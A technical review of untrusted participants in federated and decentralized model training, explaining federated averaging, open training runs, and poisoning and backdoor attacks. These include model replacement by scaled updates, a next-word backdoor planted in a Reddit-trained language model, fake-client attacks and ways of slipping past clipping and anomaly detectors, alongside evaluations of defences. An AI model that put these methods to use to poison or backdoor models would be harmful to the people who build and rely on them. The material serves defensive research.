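# Untrusted participants in federated and decentralized model training

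## How separate machines train one model

Federated and decentralized training use many machines that no one organisation controls to train a single machine-learning model. The machines may be phones that improve a shared keyboard model, the servers of hospitals that cannot legally pool their records, or computers that volunteers and paid strangers connect over the internet. Each machine, called a participant, does a share of the training and sends back a result. A coordinator, which may be a company's server or only a set of rules that all the machines follow, combines the results into the next version of the model.

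A coordinator that trains a model on machines it does not own has to plan for hardware failures, as a company does in its own datacentre, but also for participants that send random numbers, claim pay for work they skipped, or deliberately tamper with the model. Defences against these participants have four separate aims: limit the harm that one bad contribution can do, ensure that each identity belongs to a distinct party, confirm that a participant did the computation it claims, and confirm that the result helped the model. All four build on the ordinary methods of distributed training, which are easiest to understand by first assuming that participants are honest.

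### From one gradient step to an average

A neural network is, for this purpose, a long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, written θ. Training changes them so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on its training examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. One step of gradient descent moves each parameter a little the other way:

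$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

Here g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training a language model takes many thousands of these steps, each on a new batch of text.

In data parallelism, every machine holds a copy of the model and a part of the training examples. If participant k holds $n_k$ of the n examples and computes the gradient $g_k$ on them, the coordinator takes the weighted average $\sum_k (n_k/n)\,g_k$ and applies it to the shared model. This average is exactly the gradient that one machine would compute on all the examples, because the loss on all the data is the weighted average of the losses on the parts. The method creates heavy network traffic, because the machines must exchange a gradient as long as the model at every step.

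McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, the paper that gave federated learning its name, found a way to exchange less. Suppose each participant takes the gradient step itself and sends the resulting weights, and the server averages the weights. The shares $n_k/n$ add up to one, so the outcome is the same:

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(\theta - \eta\, g_k) \;=\; \theta - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

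Once the step is written like this, nothing obliges a participant to stop after one. It can make several passes over its own data before it sends anything. This is federated averaging, and its rule for round t is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \theta^{k}_{t+1}$$

where $\theta^{k}_{t+1}$ stands for participant k's weights at the end of its local training. In the experiments of McMahan and colleagues it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than averaging gradients at every step.

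Federated averaging exactly matches centralized training only when each participant takes a single local step per round. With more steps it is a heuristic, and in general the average of two neural networks can be arbitrarily bad. McMahan and colleagues tested this on two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was far worse than either network when the two started from different random weights. When they started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than the better of the two. All participants therefore load the same weights at the start of every round of federated averaging.

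### Pseudo-gradients

Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, rewrote the rule in a form that most later systems use. Instead of its new weights, a participant reports how far it moved. If the shared weights are θ and a participant has $\theta_k^{(H)}$ after H local steps, its pseudo-gradient is

$$\Delta_k = \theta - \theta_k^{(H)}$$

The coordinator averages these differences and subtracts the average from θ, perhaps after multiplying it by a second learning rate. If that rate is one, the result is plain federated averaging. (Reddi and colleagues define Δ with the opposite sign, local minus shared, so in their notation the pseudo-gradient is −Δ.) *FDA-Opt* (2025) explains that this quantity is called a "pseudo" gradient because it isn't computed by differentiating a loss, although the coordinator can use it as if it were. After one local step, it equals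 the true gradient times the local learning rate. After 500 steps, it is the net change over all of them, and the message doesn't include the individual steps.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed in *DiLoCo* that workers can take surprisingly many training steps between exchanges, even for language models. They trained a 150-million-parameter model with eight workers that exchanged pseudo-gradients once every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism, with the same amount of computation and 500 times as much communication, reached 15.30. The eight workers started from a model that had already trained for 24,000 steps, but starting from random weights raised the final perplexity by only about 0.1.

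Taking more local steps between exchanges does reduce the model's quality. Going from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9% in the same study. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average movement becomes a worse approximation of the update that tightly synchronised machines would have made.

### One round with three participants

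In a simple example, three participants with equal amounts of data train a model with a single parameter θ, currently 10. Each participant's loss is ½(θ − a)², where a is the value of θ that best fits its data. The gradient is θ − a, so with a learning rate of 0.5, each local step halves the distance between θ and a. Each participant takes two steps.

| Participant | Best value for its data | After step 1 | After step 2 | Pseudo-gradient |
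|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| C | 14 | 12 | 13 | 10 − 13 = −3 |

The average pseudo-gradient is (6 + 3 − 3)/3 = 2, so the new shared value is 10 − 2 = 8. Averaging the three final values, 4, 7 and 13, also gives 8. Two ordinary gradient steps on the pooled data would give 8 too, but only because the three loss curves have the same shape. In a real network, the two procedures give different results. The weights also affect the result. If C held half of all the examples and A and B a quarter each, the weighted average would be 0.75 and the new value 9.25.

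The coordinator receives only 6, 3 and −3. C is honest, and its update has the opposite sign from the other two because its data differ, which the literature calls heterogeneity. A participant with no data could also have sent −3, and the average would have been the same. McMahan and colleagues listed participants that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems of a deployed system, but left them outside the scope of their paper.

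### Three kinds of contribution

Participants may send a pseudo-gradient or something else, depending on how the organisers divide the work. What they send determines what a bad participant can spoil and what others can check.

**An update to the whole model.** In the case described so far, every participant holds all the weights, trains them locally and sends a gradient, a pseudo-gradient or new weights. Anyone who holds the shared model can apply the update and measure how the loss changes. But each participant needs enough hardware for the entire model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open run that produced a language model of 72 billion parameters, in which each participant needed at least eight datacentre GPUs (the processors that do most AI training).

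**The activations and gradients of one slice.** In pipeline parallelism, the organisers divide a network's layers into consecutive stages and give each participant one stage. The first participant runs a batch of text through its layers and passes the output, a block of intermediate numbers called activations, to whoever holds the second stage. This continues until the last stage, which computes the loss. Gradients then travel back through the stages, and each participant uses them to adjust its own layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of this type, Pluralis-8B, in which consumer GPUs did most of the computation and no contributor held the complete weights. Several participants held copies of each stage and periodically averaged part of their weights, a smaller-scale version of the averaging described in earlier sections. A wrong activation is harder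 to judge than a wrong whole-model update, because it has meaning only for the neighbouring stages and only for that batch.

**Rollouts.** In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of answer more likely. Each generated text is called a rollout. Generating rollouts takes a lot of computation but, unlike gradient averaging, little coordination, because participants don't have to wait for each other. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) had outside machines generate the rollouts and computed every weight update on central machines that they trusted. A participant in such a run can influence the weights only through the text that the trusted machines learn from.

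### Phones, institutions and open runs

Federated learning began with phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) cites Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's QuickType as products that use it. The training data are what people type, and they stay on the phone. In a typical round, the server picks between 50 and 5,000 devices that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, sends them the current weights, and uses their updates to produce the next version of the model. Routinely, 5% or more of these devices drop out. The whole population may be anywhere from a million to ten billion devices. A given phone will probably take part only once in a training task, and the server generally does not track phones by identity, so it has no history for judging a phone's update.

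When institutions such as hospitals, drug companies or insurers train a model together, the participants are few and known. Avent and colleagues give 2 to 100 as the usual range, and *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds. Each institution keeps its own records, can be addressed by name by the coordinator, and can take part in every round. An institution that misbehaves can in principle be traced and held to a contract, which is hardly possible with an anonymous phone.

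In both settings, the coordinator can read each participant's update unless the system's designers prevent it. Designers often want to prevent it because an update can reveal something about the data used to compute it. They usually use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates but hides the individual ones. The other participants normally receive only the new shared model.

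In open runs over the internet, by contrast, the organisers are short of computing power rather than data, and the training text is usually public. In Covenant-72B, the organisers placed prepared web text in online storage and assigned portions of it to participants. Participants put their pseudo-gradients in storage that all the others could read, and each participant downloaded the selected ones and averaged them itself. Because there is no private data to protect, there is no need to hide updates from inspection. However, the organisers know less about who is taking part. Some runs are whitelisted, meaning that the organisers approve each participant, while others are permissionless and admit anyone who meets the technical conditions.

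Open runs became practical once training needed far less communication. Avraham and colleagues estimate that exchanging full gradients over home connections would take tens of minutes per step, compared with less than a second for a step in a datacentre. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged pseudo-gradients only once every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. Together, these measures cut traffic roughly 4,400-fold compared with sending uncompressed gradients at every step. The runs are still small by industry standards. In *ImportAI 449*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, Clark put Covenant-72B at about 160 chips, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of thousands.

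When strangers can join a training run, someone has to decide whose work counts. A coordinator hands out tasks, sets deadlines and combines results, while validators check or score what participants send. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which validators regularly post their scores on a public blockchain, a record of transactions that many parties keep jointly so that none of them has to act as the central bookkeeper. The scores determine how much each participant earns. Because a dishonest scorer could do as much damage as a dishonest participant, validators must put up stake, a deposit, usually of a cryptocurrency, that its owner can lose for misconduct. Taking away stake is called slashing. Jaghouar and colleagues applied slashing to participants as well, and evicted any machine whose rollouts failed the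 checks. These systems still had some central points. INTELLECT-2 used a central server to distribute tasks, and in the system of Lidin and colleagues, the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of participants whose updates entered the average.

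## What an untrusted participant may want and be able to do

A coordinator that receives a bad update usually can't tell why it is bad. In the example with three participants, A should have sent 6. Suppose A is honest, but a faulty chip flips one bit of that number. In the standard 32-bit format, this can turn 6 into about 1.1 × 10²⁰. The average of the three updates is then about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ instead of 2, which ruins the model. A saboteur would do much the same on purpose. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) attacked plain averaging by multiplying a harmful update by a constant such as 10²⁰. They note that a server trying to detect bad updates can't tell sabotage from an arbitrary system failure.

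Researchers often use one worst-case model for both accidents and attacks. A Byzantine participant may send any message, for any reason, and may coordinate with other Byzantine participants. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, trace the term to a 1982 paper on distributed computing and apply it to hardware and software failures, corrupted data and malice. The model suits mathematical proofs, because a rule that withstands arbitrary messages withstands both accidents and attacks. It is less useful for choosing practical defences, because troublesome participants want different things.

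A crashed participant sends nothing, so the coordinator notices the missing result and averages the others. A faulty participant sends a wrong result that its owner believes is right. A free-rider wants credit or payment without doing the training, so it has an incentive to send something that looks normal. Lidin and colleagues describe two ways to do this in an open run: copying another participant's pseudo-gradient before the round closes, and registering several times to submit the same pseudo-gradient under each name.

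A saboteur wants to make the model worse, and the literature calls this attack untargeted poisoning. The damage can be small, as when Shejwalkar and colleagues imagine a company that sabotages a competitor's model so that it reaches only 78 to 82% accuracy when it could have reached 85%. Without a reliable benchmark, the competitor would assume the lower accuracy was the best it could get. A participant that plants a backdoor wants the model to work normally on almost all inputs and misbehave only on those the attacker has chosen, such as pictures of cars with stripes in the background.

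### Four separate guarantees

No one defence deals with all of these participants. A coordinator may want any of four guarantees:

- **Limited harm:** a bad contribution can't move the model far from where the honest ones would have taken it.
- **Distinct identity:** each participant that the coordinator counts is a separate party.
- **Work done:** the participant carried out the computation that it claims.
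- **Work useful:** the contribution improved the model.

None of them implies another. The table gives a counterexample for every pairing, assuming that the coordinator takes a plain average over many participants.

| Case | Harm limited? | Distinct party? | Claimed work done? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger skips the training and sends zeros | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An honest machine has a faulty chip that produces a huge number | No | Yes | No | No |
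| A participant trains correctly on data that contain a backdoor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, on ordinary inputs |
| A participant trains correctly on a few examples with wrong labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One party trains honestly on ten machines under ten names | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A participant departs from the prescribed recipe and improves the model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A participant who poisons their training data to plant a backdoor is the hardest to detect. A validator that repeats the computation on the same data will get the same update and accept it. A validator that measures the loss on ordinary examples may also accept the update, because most of the training was genuine and those examples don't trigger the backdoor.

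Changing the recipe causes the opposite problem. Lidin and colleagues gave participants a baseline training script and let them alter it. A participant that processed more text than the script called for would fail an exact check of the prescribed computation, even though its update might be better than the prescribed one. Their system, Gauntlet, therefore scores the effect of an update. The party with ten names does no damage while it follows the rules, but a coordinator that relies on an honest majority has counted it as ten parties.

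### The attacker's powers

Any claim that a defence works depends on assumptions about the attacker, and an important one is whether the attacker can alter the update itself or only the data behind it. In data poisoning, the participant's software runs as intended on bad examples. A common method is label flipping. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the attacker changes each label y to 9 − y, so pictures of a 3 now carry the label 6. Because the software still computes the update, the attacker can't set it to any value, as an attacker who controls the update directly could. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this limit with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is 0 or 1 whatever the data.

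On a phone, that control requires breaking into the device. In an open run, participants own their machines and can run any program they like, so anyone who joins can poison updates directly.

Designers also have to decide what to assume the attacker knows. The coordinator sends the model to every participant, so researchers often assume that the attacker can read the weights, as Kairouz and colleagues note in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. Assuming that the attacker also knows other participants' updates is a stronger assumption. The Little Is Enough attack takes the average of the honest updates and shifts each number by a small multiple of its standard deviation across those updates, so that the result passes for ordinary variation. The attacker therefore needs the honest updates or a good estimate of them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security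 Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, call direct access to these updates unrealistic for phones, partly because an attacker that waits for the slowest honest device may miss the deadline. This objection is weaker for runs such as Covenant-72B, where participants can read each other's updates.

An attacker who knows the defence can send an update that falls just below its threshold for rejection. Shejwalkar and colleagues built such an attack by training the model to increase its loss on good data, then searching for the scaling factor that would move the combined update furthest from the average of the honest updates. The scale matters because a robust rule discards updates that are too large, while updates that are too small have no effect. Several attackers can send copies of the same update in one round, and according to Kairouz and colleagues, they may also coordinate across rounds.

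How often an attacker takes part depends on the setting. A hospital in a group of ten may contribute to every round, while a phone takes part only when the server picks it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the server draws ten of 100 participants at random each round. An adversary would need to control about 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four attackers into a round.

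Random selection can still produce rounds with far more attackers than average, however. *FedVal* (2023) considers a system in which 10% of participants are malicious and the server draws 30 per round. By the binomial distribution, the chance that nine or more of the 30 are malicious is about 0.2% in any one round, but the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 rounds is about 87%. The chance that any of those 1,000 rounds has more than 40% attackers is only about 0.2%. A defence therefore needs to tolerate a share of attackers well above the average, but it does not need to handle every possible share.

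### How many attackers are realistic?

Much of the research assumes that attackers control a large share of the participants. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) calls 20% a common benchmark. In the earlier work on untargeted poisoning that Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed, 50 to 100 participants all took part in every round, and the attacker controlled 20 to 50% of them.

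Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that these numbers are unrealistic for phones. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million devices. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, or rent a network of hijacked ones, but would also have to evade malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training code. Those engineers could make money more directly by stealing passwords. The paper proposes ceilings of 0.1% of participants for data poisoning and 0.01% for update poisoning, based on surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not on counts of hijacked phones. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each.

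They then simulated 1,000 to 34,000 participants, and the server selected 25 to 50 of them per round. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy under plain averaging.

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Update poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

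(The paper is inconsistent about FEMNIST and elsewhere gives the accuracy loss as about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for update poisoning.) When the server also capped the size of each update, most attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point, even with 1% of participants malicious. The paper argues that update poisoning is impractical when the participants are institutions, because an attacker would have to stay inside the systems of a bank or hospital throughout training. Poisoned data from the institutions' customers had no effect, even when the server used plain averaging.

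The result for capped updates is more convincing than the one for plain averaging. With 50 participants per round and 0.01% attackers, the server picks an attacker about once in 200 rounds. With 5,000 per round, the upper end of the usual range for phones, the chance of picking at least one is about 39% every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that a single selected attacker stops plain averaging from learning further. They also scored each attack by the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, so a model that an attacker wrecked near the end could still score well.

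Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, replied that security concerns the worst case, such as an attacker whom the server happens to pick near the end. Their main objection, though, was that an attacker needn't hijack real phones. Software that imitates a phone can run many copies on one computer, each posing as a participant. These fakes have no real data, but they do receive the current model $w^t$. In the attack that Cao and Gong designed, the adversary generates a useless model $w'$ with random weights, and every fake sends

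$$g^t = \lambda\,(w' - w^t)$$

where λ is a large number, a million in most of their tests. The updates all pull towards the same useless model in every round, so their effects add up, whereas random noise partly cancels out.

Adding 10 fake participants to 1,000 genuine ones reduced the accuracy of a model trained with plain averaging to that of random guessing. Cao and Gong also tested the trimmed mean, a robust rule that discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. On the shopping records, accuracy fell by 32 points with 10% fakes and by 49 points with 25%, even though the server knew how many fakes there were. Also capping the size of updates didn't solve the problem. On a set of clothing images, the trimmed mean with the best cap gave 68% accuracy under attack, compared with 85% with no cap and no attack.

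Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the operator keeps fake accounts out, so this doesn't refute their conclusion under that assumption. They wrote that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, accept that fakes can't get into systems such as Google's keyboard in large numbers, but expect them in applications with weaker protection. They also tested a mixed attack, in which the attacker hijacks a few real devices and uses their data to generate synthetic data for many fakes. The following results are for classifying small photographs into ten classes, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. The server used the median of the updates, and about 20% of participants were malicious.

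| Attack | Assumed cost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hijacked devices | $20,000 | 10.6% |
| 251 fakes | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 hijacked device and 249 fakes | $250 | 13.3% |

The prices are illustrative because they assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred has the right application. But a single real device supplied most of what the fakes lacked.

Researchers still disagree about what share of attackers is realistic. *BadSampler* (2024) stayed within the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed, while *XFED* (2026) tested attackers at 1 to 30% of 10,000 simulated participants. Chen and colleagues largely side with the sceptics and report that idealised tests often overstate the danger. Yet they call 1 to 10% practical, and even the low end of that range is 100 times the earlier ceiling for update poisoning. They also compared 14 federated learning platforms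 and list robust aggregation rules for only three, so undefended averaging is a realistic target. Research on defences can also be too optimistic. Of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed, about 30% used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are hard to poison, and 40% used simplistic attacks.

A low share of attackers is less reassuring for backdoors than for untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, and they note in their appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although it barely affects overall accuracy.

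Their argument is weakest where anyone may join. An attacker in an open run doesn't need to break into a phone or hide from malware scanners. Open runs are also small. Gauntlet averaged the 15 highest-scoring updates in each round, so one participant supplied 6.7% of the average, more than 600 times the proposed 0.01% ceiling. Random selection protected the simulated phones by leaving most rounds free of attackers, but Gauntlet selects by score, so a participant that keeps a high score can enter the average round after round.

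Lidin and colleagues scaled all updates to the same size so that none could dominate. They acknowledge that a participant might still do harm that the scoring doesn't detect, or send one damaging update before its score falls. The remaining barrier is the price of hardware, and a run that pays for useful updates may cover part of it for an attacker whose updates pass as useful.

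## Model replacement: how one participant can plant a backdoor

Averaging dilutes a backdoor planted by a single participant. If one participant in ten trains on poisoned data and sends the result, the average keeps a tenth of the change, and updates from honest participants in later rounds soon undo it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that the attacker can cancel this dilution by scaling up the update before sending it.

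### Solving the average for one update

Let $u_k$ be participant k's weights after local training minus the shared weights θ, which is the pseudo-gradient with its sign reversed. A coordinator that takes a plain average over m participants computes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} u_k$$

The attacker first trains a model X that does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. It then looks for the update that makes $\theta_{t+1}$ equal to X. If the attacker is participant m, rearranging the formula gives

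$$u_m = m\,(X - \theta_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} u_k \;\approx\; m\,(X - \theta_t)$$

The approximation works best late in training, when the honest updates nearly cancel out. The attacker then doesn't need to know what anyone else sent. It multiplies its own change by m to offset the division by m in the average.

Suppose ten participants share a model with a single weight, currently 2.0, and the attacker wants it to be 3.0. Nine honest participants each send +0.01 and the attacker sends +10. The average is (0.09 + 10)/10 = 1.009, so the new weight is 3.009. If the attacker had sent +1, the change it actually wanted, the weight would have reached only 2.109.

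Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a slightly more general rule, in which the server multiplies the sum of the updates by η/n, where η is the server's learning rate and n is the number of participants in the whole system. The attacker's factor is then n/η. An attacker who doesn't know these numbers can raise the factor from round to round and check how well the backdoor works. A factor below n/η doesn't fully replace the model, but it can still plant the backdoor.

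### What the first experiments found

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks. For the first, 100 participants trained a network with 2.7 million parameters to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and the server picked ten participants per round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. For the second, each of 83,293 Reddit users counted as a participant, and the server picked 100 per round to train a network with 10 million parameters to predict the next word. One backdoor made it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The scaling factor was 100 in both tasks.

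When the server picked a single attacker in a single round, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time right afterwards, and accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change. It then worked less often as honest training continued, although even a weak word backdoor remained effective for more than 20 rounds. An attacker who only poisoned its data, without scaling up its update, failed to plant the backdoor in one round.

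Plain data poisoning worked when the attacker controlled many more participants. On the photographs, it needed 20% of participants to match what model replacement achieved with 1%. On Reddit, model replacement reached 50% average success with 0.01% of participants, or about eight users. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many users data poisoning needed to match that result. The introduction gives 400, while the results section gives 2.5%, or about 2,000. Data poisoning therefore needed either 50 or 250 times as many users as model replacement.

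The success rates on photographs come from a narrow test of 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three images. In a 10,000-round run on Reddit data, backdoors planted in the earliest rounds faded quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic than steady poisoning, partly because it assumes that attackers strike when the model has nearly converged. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already argued that models on phones keep training after deployment, so an attacker may get many chances to join when the model is nearly converged.

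### Clipping, noise and patient attackers

An update that is a hundred times too large is easy to limit. The norm of an update, written ‖u‖, is its overall length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Norm clipping shrinks any update whose norm exceeds a limit S and leaves the others alone:

$$u' = u \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert u\rVert}\right)$$

In the example with ten participants, a limit of 0.05 turns the attacker's +10 into +0.05. The weight then moves by (0.09 + 0.05)/10 = 0.014, and the attacker contributes only 0.005 of that. At this rate, the attacker would need 200 rounds to push the weight from 2.0 to 3.0 by itself, and honest updates might pull the weight back in the meantime.

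In 2019, Sun and colleagues studied clipping combined with a small amount of random noise that the server adds to the average. If the noise is typically about 0.01, it hides an attacker's push of 0.005 in any one round. But the noise changes direction at random and mostly cancels out. Over 200 rounds, it would add up to about 0.14, while the attacker's pushes would add up to 1. Noise is therefore much less effective against an attacker who takes part in many rounds.

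Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested this combination on the Reddit task, with 1,000 participants per round. The server has to tell participants the limit, so the attacker scaled its update to that size. The backdoor still worked for some sentences when the attacker controlled 50 of the participants. A lower limit or more noise stopped the backdoor but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting words.

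Their results also showed that some backdoors need much smaller updates than others. With a scaling factor of 80, planting "pasta from Astoria is delicious" took an update with a norm of 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" halved the norm to 26.7. For detectors that look at more than size, the attacker can make concealment part of its training. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

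where the first term measures errors on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, the second measures how unusual the model looks to the detector, and α sets the balance between them. This requires the attacker to know, or correctly guess, how the detector works.

In 2020, Wang and colleagues built an attack that uses rare inputs as triggers. Honest participants hardly ever have such inputs, so their training does little to correct the model's answers to them. The attacker also pulls its weights back towards the shared model during local training, so that its update resembles an honest one. Clipping did almost nothing against rare-input attacks in *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs published attacks and defences under common settings. On handwritten characters, the backdoor worked 91.6% of the time without a defence and 93.8% with clipping.

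### Lasting after the attacker leaves

Honest training gradually weakens a backdoor because it changes the same weights. Neurotoxin, an attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, avoids this by confining the backdoor to weights that honest updates barely change.

Later tests only partly support this technique. Dao and colleagues found that its effect depends on whether the attackers share the same training data. Attackers with different data pick different weights, and together they cover more of the weights that honest participants use, so honest training erases the backdoor more easily. They also criticise the original evaluation for using the same dataset to plant the backdoor and to test it.

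The server's learning rate also affects how long a backdoor lasts. In BackFed, a high rate let attackers plant a backdoor faster, but it faded sooner once they left. With a low rate, both happened more slowly. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

Two newer attacks, A3FL and IBA, optimise the trigger as well as the update. They search for changes to an image that push the current model towards the attacker's chosen class, then train the model to respond more strongly to these changes. On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues measured attack success rates of up to 60% before the attackers had poisoned the model. Much of the effect therefore comes from a weakness that honestly trained image models already have, and a defence that only inspects or limits updates can't remove that weakness.

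### Splitting a backdoor among several participants

Several attackers can divide the trigger among them. In the distributed backdoor attack that Xie and colleagues proposed in 2020, the trigger is a pattern of four short bars, and each of four attackers trains on images containing one of the bars. Xie and colleagues reported that this attack was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than one attacker using the whole pattern.

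That comparison changed two things at once, because four attackers also send more poisoned updates than one. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared splitting a trigger among attackers with giving each of the same attackers the whole trigger. It made this comparison in 875 training runs on image models.

Adding attackers raised the success rate in every configuration they measured, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers, with the same tuning, changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. They also approximated the original experiment, in which attackers send scaled updates one after another. After 100 further honest rounds, the success rate was 8.5 points higher for four attackers with one bar of the trigger each than for a single attacker who attacked once, which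 matches the advantage that Xie and colleagues reported. But it was 22.8 points higher for four attackers who each used the whole trigger, and a single attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of them.

Splitting did help when the bars were far apart. With one bar in each corner of the image, the split trigger outperformed the whole one by 16.6 points on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds. The split backdoor was also harder to remove. After repair with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, the split backdoor still succeeded 58.4% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the whole one.

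A model trained on separate bars also reacts to each bar by itself. In a typical case, its best single bar was 86% as effective as the full pattern, compared with 19% for a model trained on the full pattern. A defender who tests only the full pattern could therefore miss a working trigger. Lian and colleagues looked at 15 papers that test attacks or defences against the distributed attack, and none checked the individual pieces.

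The attack also depends on which participants the server picks. BackFed's server picks them at random, so it rarely picks the attackers together, and the split trigger succeeded only 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for a fixed patch.

### Filtering out suspicious updates

Clipping keeps every update but limits its size, while filtering is meant to discard the malicious ones. FLAME (Nguyen et al., 2022) uses both. It groups updates by direction, discards those outside the main group, clips the rest to their median norm, and adds noise.

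Dao and colleagues tested FLAME and 12 other defences. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker controls 10 of 100 participants, the server picks ten per round, and 20 of the 64 images in each malicious batch carry the trigger. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds. The table shows the percentage of triggered images that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted, averaged over the last 30 of those rounds. In the first column of results, all ten malicious participants take part in a single round and scale their updates. In the other columns, they send unscaled updates whenever the server picks them.

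| Defence | Scaled, one round | Fixed patch | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 58.2 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Norm clipping | 0.0 | 48.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 57.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100 |
| Robust Learning Rate | 0.0 | 11.3 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 |
| FLAME | not reported | 84.2 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100 |

Clipping completely stopped the scaled attack, which is model replacement as Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed it, but hardly affected attackers who returned round after round. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, did well against the fixed patch but failed when several attackers sent similar scaled updates in the same round. Krum's success also depends on the data. On handwritten characters, it cut the fixed patch's success rate to 0.2%, but backdoors triggered by rare inputs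 worked 96.5% of the time.

Robust Learning Rate has the best results against rare inputs and IBA. For each parameter, it checks whether enough participants' updates move it in the same direction, and reverses the step if they don't. But every attack on CIFAR-10 reached 100% success in at least one round. Even without an attack, a handwriting model trained with this defence reached only 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

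FLAME did worse than no defense in this test. Against the fixed patch, it caught 11.5% of the malicious updates, and about 96% of the updates it discarded were honest, which left the attackers with a larger share of the average. Part of the difference from the undefended model may also come from the server's learning rate, which Dao and colleagues fixed at 0.1 only for the methods that use one.

Lian and colleagues got much better results from FLAME. When four of 100 participants used the whole trigger, FLAME cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 27.7%, while clipping with noise left it at 71.5%. On handwritten digits and clothing images, FLAME brought the rate below 3%. The gap with BackFed may be partly because Lian and colleagues used fewer attackers, who put the trigger on only five images in each CIFAR-10 batch of 64. Software may also explain some of it. Dao and colleagues warn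 that FLAME's grouping step is sensitive to its settings, and Lian and colleagues had to repeat all their CIFAR-10 defence runs after finding an error in how their code handled some of the network's statistics. FLAME may therefore work against a few participants who each poison a small share of their data, but these results don't justify relying on it when 10% of participants are malicious.

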